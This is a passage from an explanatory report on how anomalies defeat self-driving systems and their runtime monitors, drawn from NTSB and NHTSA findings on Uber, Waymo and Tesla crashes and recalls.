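Guerin and colleagues warn that the same monitor may perform differently with a new model or in a new setting, so even retraining the runway detector would require a new trial. The averages also don't show when the rejections occur. If the 41% of rejected runway images were spread evenly over every approach, the aircraft would still get frequent position updates. If they came from a few approaches, the system would fail completely on those landings, though the safety gain and availability cost would be the same.

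## Failures of deployed systems

Accident investigations and recall reports describe anomalies that arose during operation, whereas engineers chose the anomalies for the industrial trials in advance. Some of these reports trace how an error in one component led to a collision. Failures of road vehicles in the United States are well documented because manufacturers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of a safety defect even after fixing it (NBC Washington, *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*).

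A self-driving system detects objects, labels them, tracks them over time, predicts where each will go and plans the car's path. Predicting an object's path is a regression task because the output is a series of future positions. Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so an error can spread even if every later step works as designed.

The table lists six cases, five from driverless cars and one from a driver assistance system. The official reports don't use the anomaly classes of the research literature, so the classes in the second column are an interpretation.

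| Case | Anomaly | What failed first | Monitor or other safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: chains and gates | Thin objects that are hard to see | Detection | None reported |
| Uber: woman with a bicycle | Known objects in an unusual combination | Classification | An inattentive operator |
| Waymo: towed pickup | Known object in an unusual state | Motion prediction | None reported |
| Waymo: flooded road | Changed conditions | Choice of response | The car detected the water but only slowed down |
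| Tesla: glare and dust | Changed conditions | Detection, along with its monitor | The monitor missed the problem or gave a late alert |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes | Known objects in an unusual arrangement | Recognition of the closure, or choice of response | Slower driving in suspected construction zones, after an update |

### Chains and gates

Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers. According to NBC Washington, the software sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects. The planner then had no obstacle to avoid, so the car drove on. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated all 1,212 affected cars before it issued a recall.

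These crashes are real examples of the missing bounding boxes that lower unknown recall in detection experiments. The software may have missed some of the barriers because they are thin. A chain 1 centimetre thick and 20 metres away is less than one pixel high in a camera image that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree view.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On a March night in 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. These are the main steps from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

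| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follows the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follows the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
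| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves into the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as following a lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. In simplified form, if $p_t$ is an object's position at time $t$ and $\delta$ is the time between two measurements, its predicted position $s$ seconds later is

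$$\hat{p}_{t+s} = p_t + s \cdot \frac{p_t - p_{t-\delta}}{\delta}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian is 5 metres from the car's path and approaches it at 1.5 metres a second. The formula predicts she will reach it in 3.3 seconds. Without $p_{t-\delta}$ the system can't compute her speed, and if it treats her as standing still, it predicts she will stay 5 metres away. The sensors kept detecting her, but an unstable label in the classification task produced a wrong number in the regression task.

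Even with a stable label, the system might not have predicted the crossing. It assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from their observed speed, and only while their label stayed the same. Fortune (2019) quotes a stronger statement from the investigation, that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

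The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around the woman. It then delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, and the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

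With a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in time. It was then about 48 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within Uber's limits for ordinary braking, so the system wouldn't have had to treat the situation as an emergency.

The route, speed and darkness were within Uber's operating limits and the system reported no sensor fault, so a check of the operational design domain (ODD) would have accepted the scene. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking and relied on the operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

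A monitor that examines the recent past, as Kaakai and Raffi propose, might have reacted to the changing labels. Whether it would have been practical depends on how often the labels of harmless objects also changed, and the crash data alone cannot show that.

### A pickup towed at an angle

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in a central turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the Waymo's lane. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, and the collisions caused only minor damage.

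Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. The pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it, which Waymo (2024) calls a "persistent orientation mismatch". A vehicle's orientation normally indicates where it is about to go, but a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck pulls it. Motion prediction therefore seems to have failed on an object that the car could detect.

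The recall report mentions no monitor, but a monitor could check for this kind of error because the true position becomes known moments after the prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a pickup will leave the lane at 1 metre a second, but the pickup holds its position in the lane. After two seconds, the prediction is off by 2 metres. If the system makes a new prediction every second and each is wrong in the same direction, a cumulative sum of the errors would keep growing. The monitor would still have to raise the alarm early enough for the car to brake.

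The second collision also shows that errors in a fleet are not independent. All 444 cars in the recall had the affected software, so any of them might have made the same mistake behind that tow truck. A warning from the first car to the others could have helped, even without a better anomaly score. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions.

### Correct detection followed by the wrong response

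In some cases, the car detected the problem but responded wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

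Detecting the water would count as a success on a benchmark, but a trial that measured safety gain would show little or no benefit, because the car slowed down and still entered the flood. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrows the operational design domain (ODD), so safety no longer depends only on how the car responds to water it has already reached. It also makes the service unavailable on some roads that turn out to be dry.

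A car can also respond correctly at first but stop responding too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Another Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection but had a collision after something hid the officer from view. That case led to a recall in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

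The collision at the intersection resembles a contextual anomaly in a time series. An image of an intersection with no visible officer is ordinary, so it contains nothing for a monitor that scores single images to flag. The car needed to keep using the officer's last signal, much as Uber's system needed to keep using the pedestrian's earlier positions.

The school-bus recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version came out on 5 November. This suggests that an update introduced the error or made it worse, since stopped school buses had not changed. An update can reduce the range of inputs a model handles correctly, even when the inputs stay the same. But the new version may not have solved the problem. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had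 worked.

### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021, leaving only cameras, and added a monitor to detect when the cameras can't see well enough. This is a rare public case of investigators examining a deployed runtime monitor.

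NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one, a car with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, and it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the early findings. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In some crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

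Most likely, glare or dust hid the road from the cameras, the detector missed an object, and the monitor, which also seems to have relied on the cameras, failed to warn the driver in time. Dario and colleagues found a similar weakness in their box abstraction, which depended on the detector it was meant to check. Radar might have provided independent evidence. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the material underlying an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

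An alert also has to leave the driver enough time to brake. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before the brakes engage, so an alert one second before a crash counts as a detection but comes too late to help.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks why the company changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks what Tesla has done to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. If engineers did this by raising the monitor's threshold, it will now miss more real problems, but nobody outside the company can yet tell whether they did. NHTSA has requested the thresholds and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitor, which would be enough to calculate its recall and false positive rate directly.

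### Repeated failures in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes on several occasions in 2026, and an update did not end the problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and later news reports give this sequence:

1. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures.
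2. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
3. In June, it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down if the car might be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.
4. Between 1 October and 6 November, there were eight more incidents in closed lanes, followed by three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.
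5. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy yet.

None of the incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury. The state still called them an imminent hazard because people were working in the closed lanes, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

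Waymo says the incidents in May may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or because it put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If the car did not recognise the zone, a monitor for unusual scenes might have helped. But if it recognised the cones and swerved between them to avoid something else, the error was in the planner, not in perception. A monitor that examines only images or activations would not have caught it.

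The cones, signs and work vehicles may each have been familiar. So may the police cars in a November case, in which a Waymo tried to overtake them while they were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. A score for new classes of object is unlikely to flag such a scene, because the unusual part is how the vehicles move together and what other drivers are supposed to do.

The problem returned after the June update, which suggests that the update did not cover every way a lane can be closed. A fix that works on every recorded incident may still fail on a new layout of cones. Seven failures in one region on a single day are also less informative than seven unrelated ones, because cars with the same software may have met the same layout.

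### Rates and counterfactuals

These cases show that certain mechanisms occur in real traffic, but not how often. Investigators start from failures, so they rarely record the times a monitor worked. Suppose one monitor encounters 10,000 dangerous episodes of glare and catches 99.9% of them, while another encounters 100 and catches 90%. Each leaves ten crashes to investigate, although the second misses a hundred times as large a share.

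The number of incidents also depends on how much the cars drive. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while their crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The recall reports include the number of closed-lane incidents but not the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so they give no failure rate.

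NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redacted federal records limit what the public can learn. A report that a system was engaged during a crash doesn't establish that the system caused it. The NTSB found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Tesla's Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

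Showing that a different monitor would have prevented an accident is even harder. The closest evidence comes from Tesla, which analyzed the nine crashes and concluded that an updated monitor "may have affected" three of them. This is weak evidence for the update, because Tesla was evaluating its own product and an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts. A stronger test would replay the sensor data from the crashes through both versions of the monitor and measure how much earlier the new one raises an alarm. It would also have to include ordinary drives, since a monitor that gave an early warning in all nine crashes might also raise false alarms whenever the sun is low.
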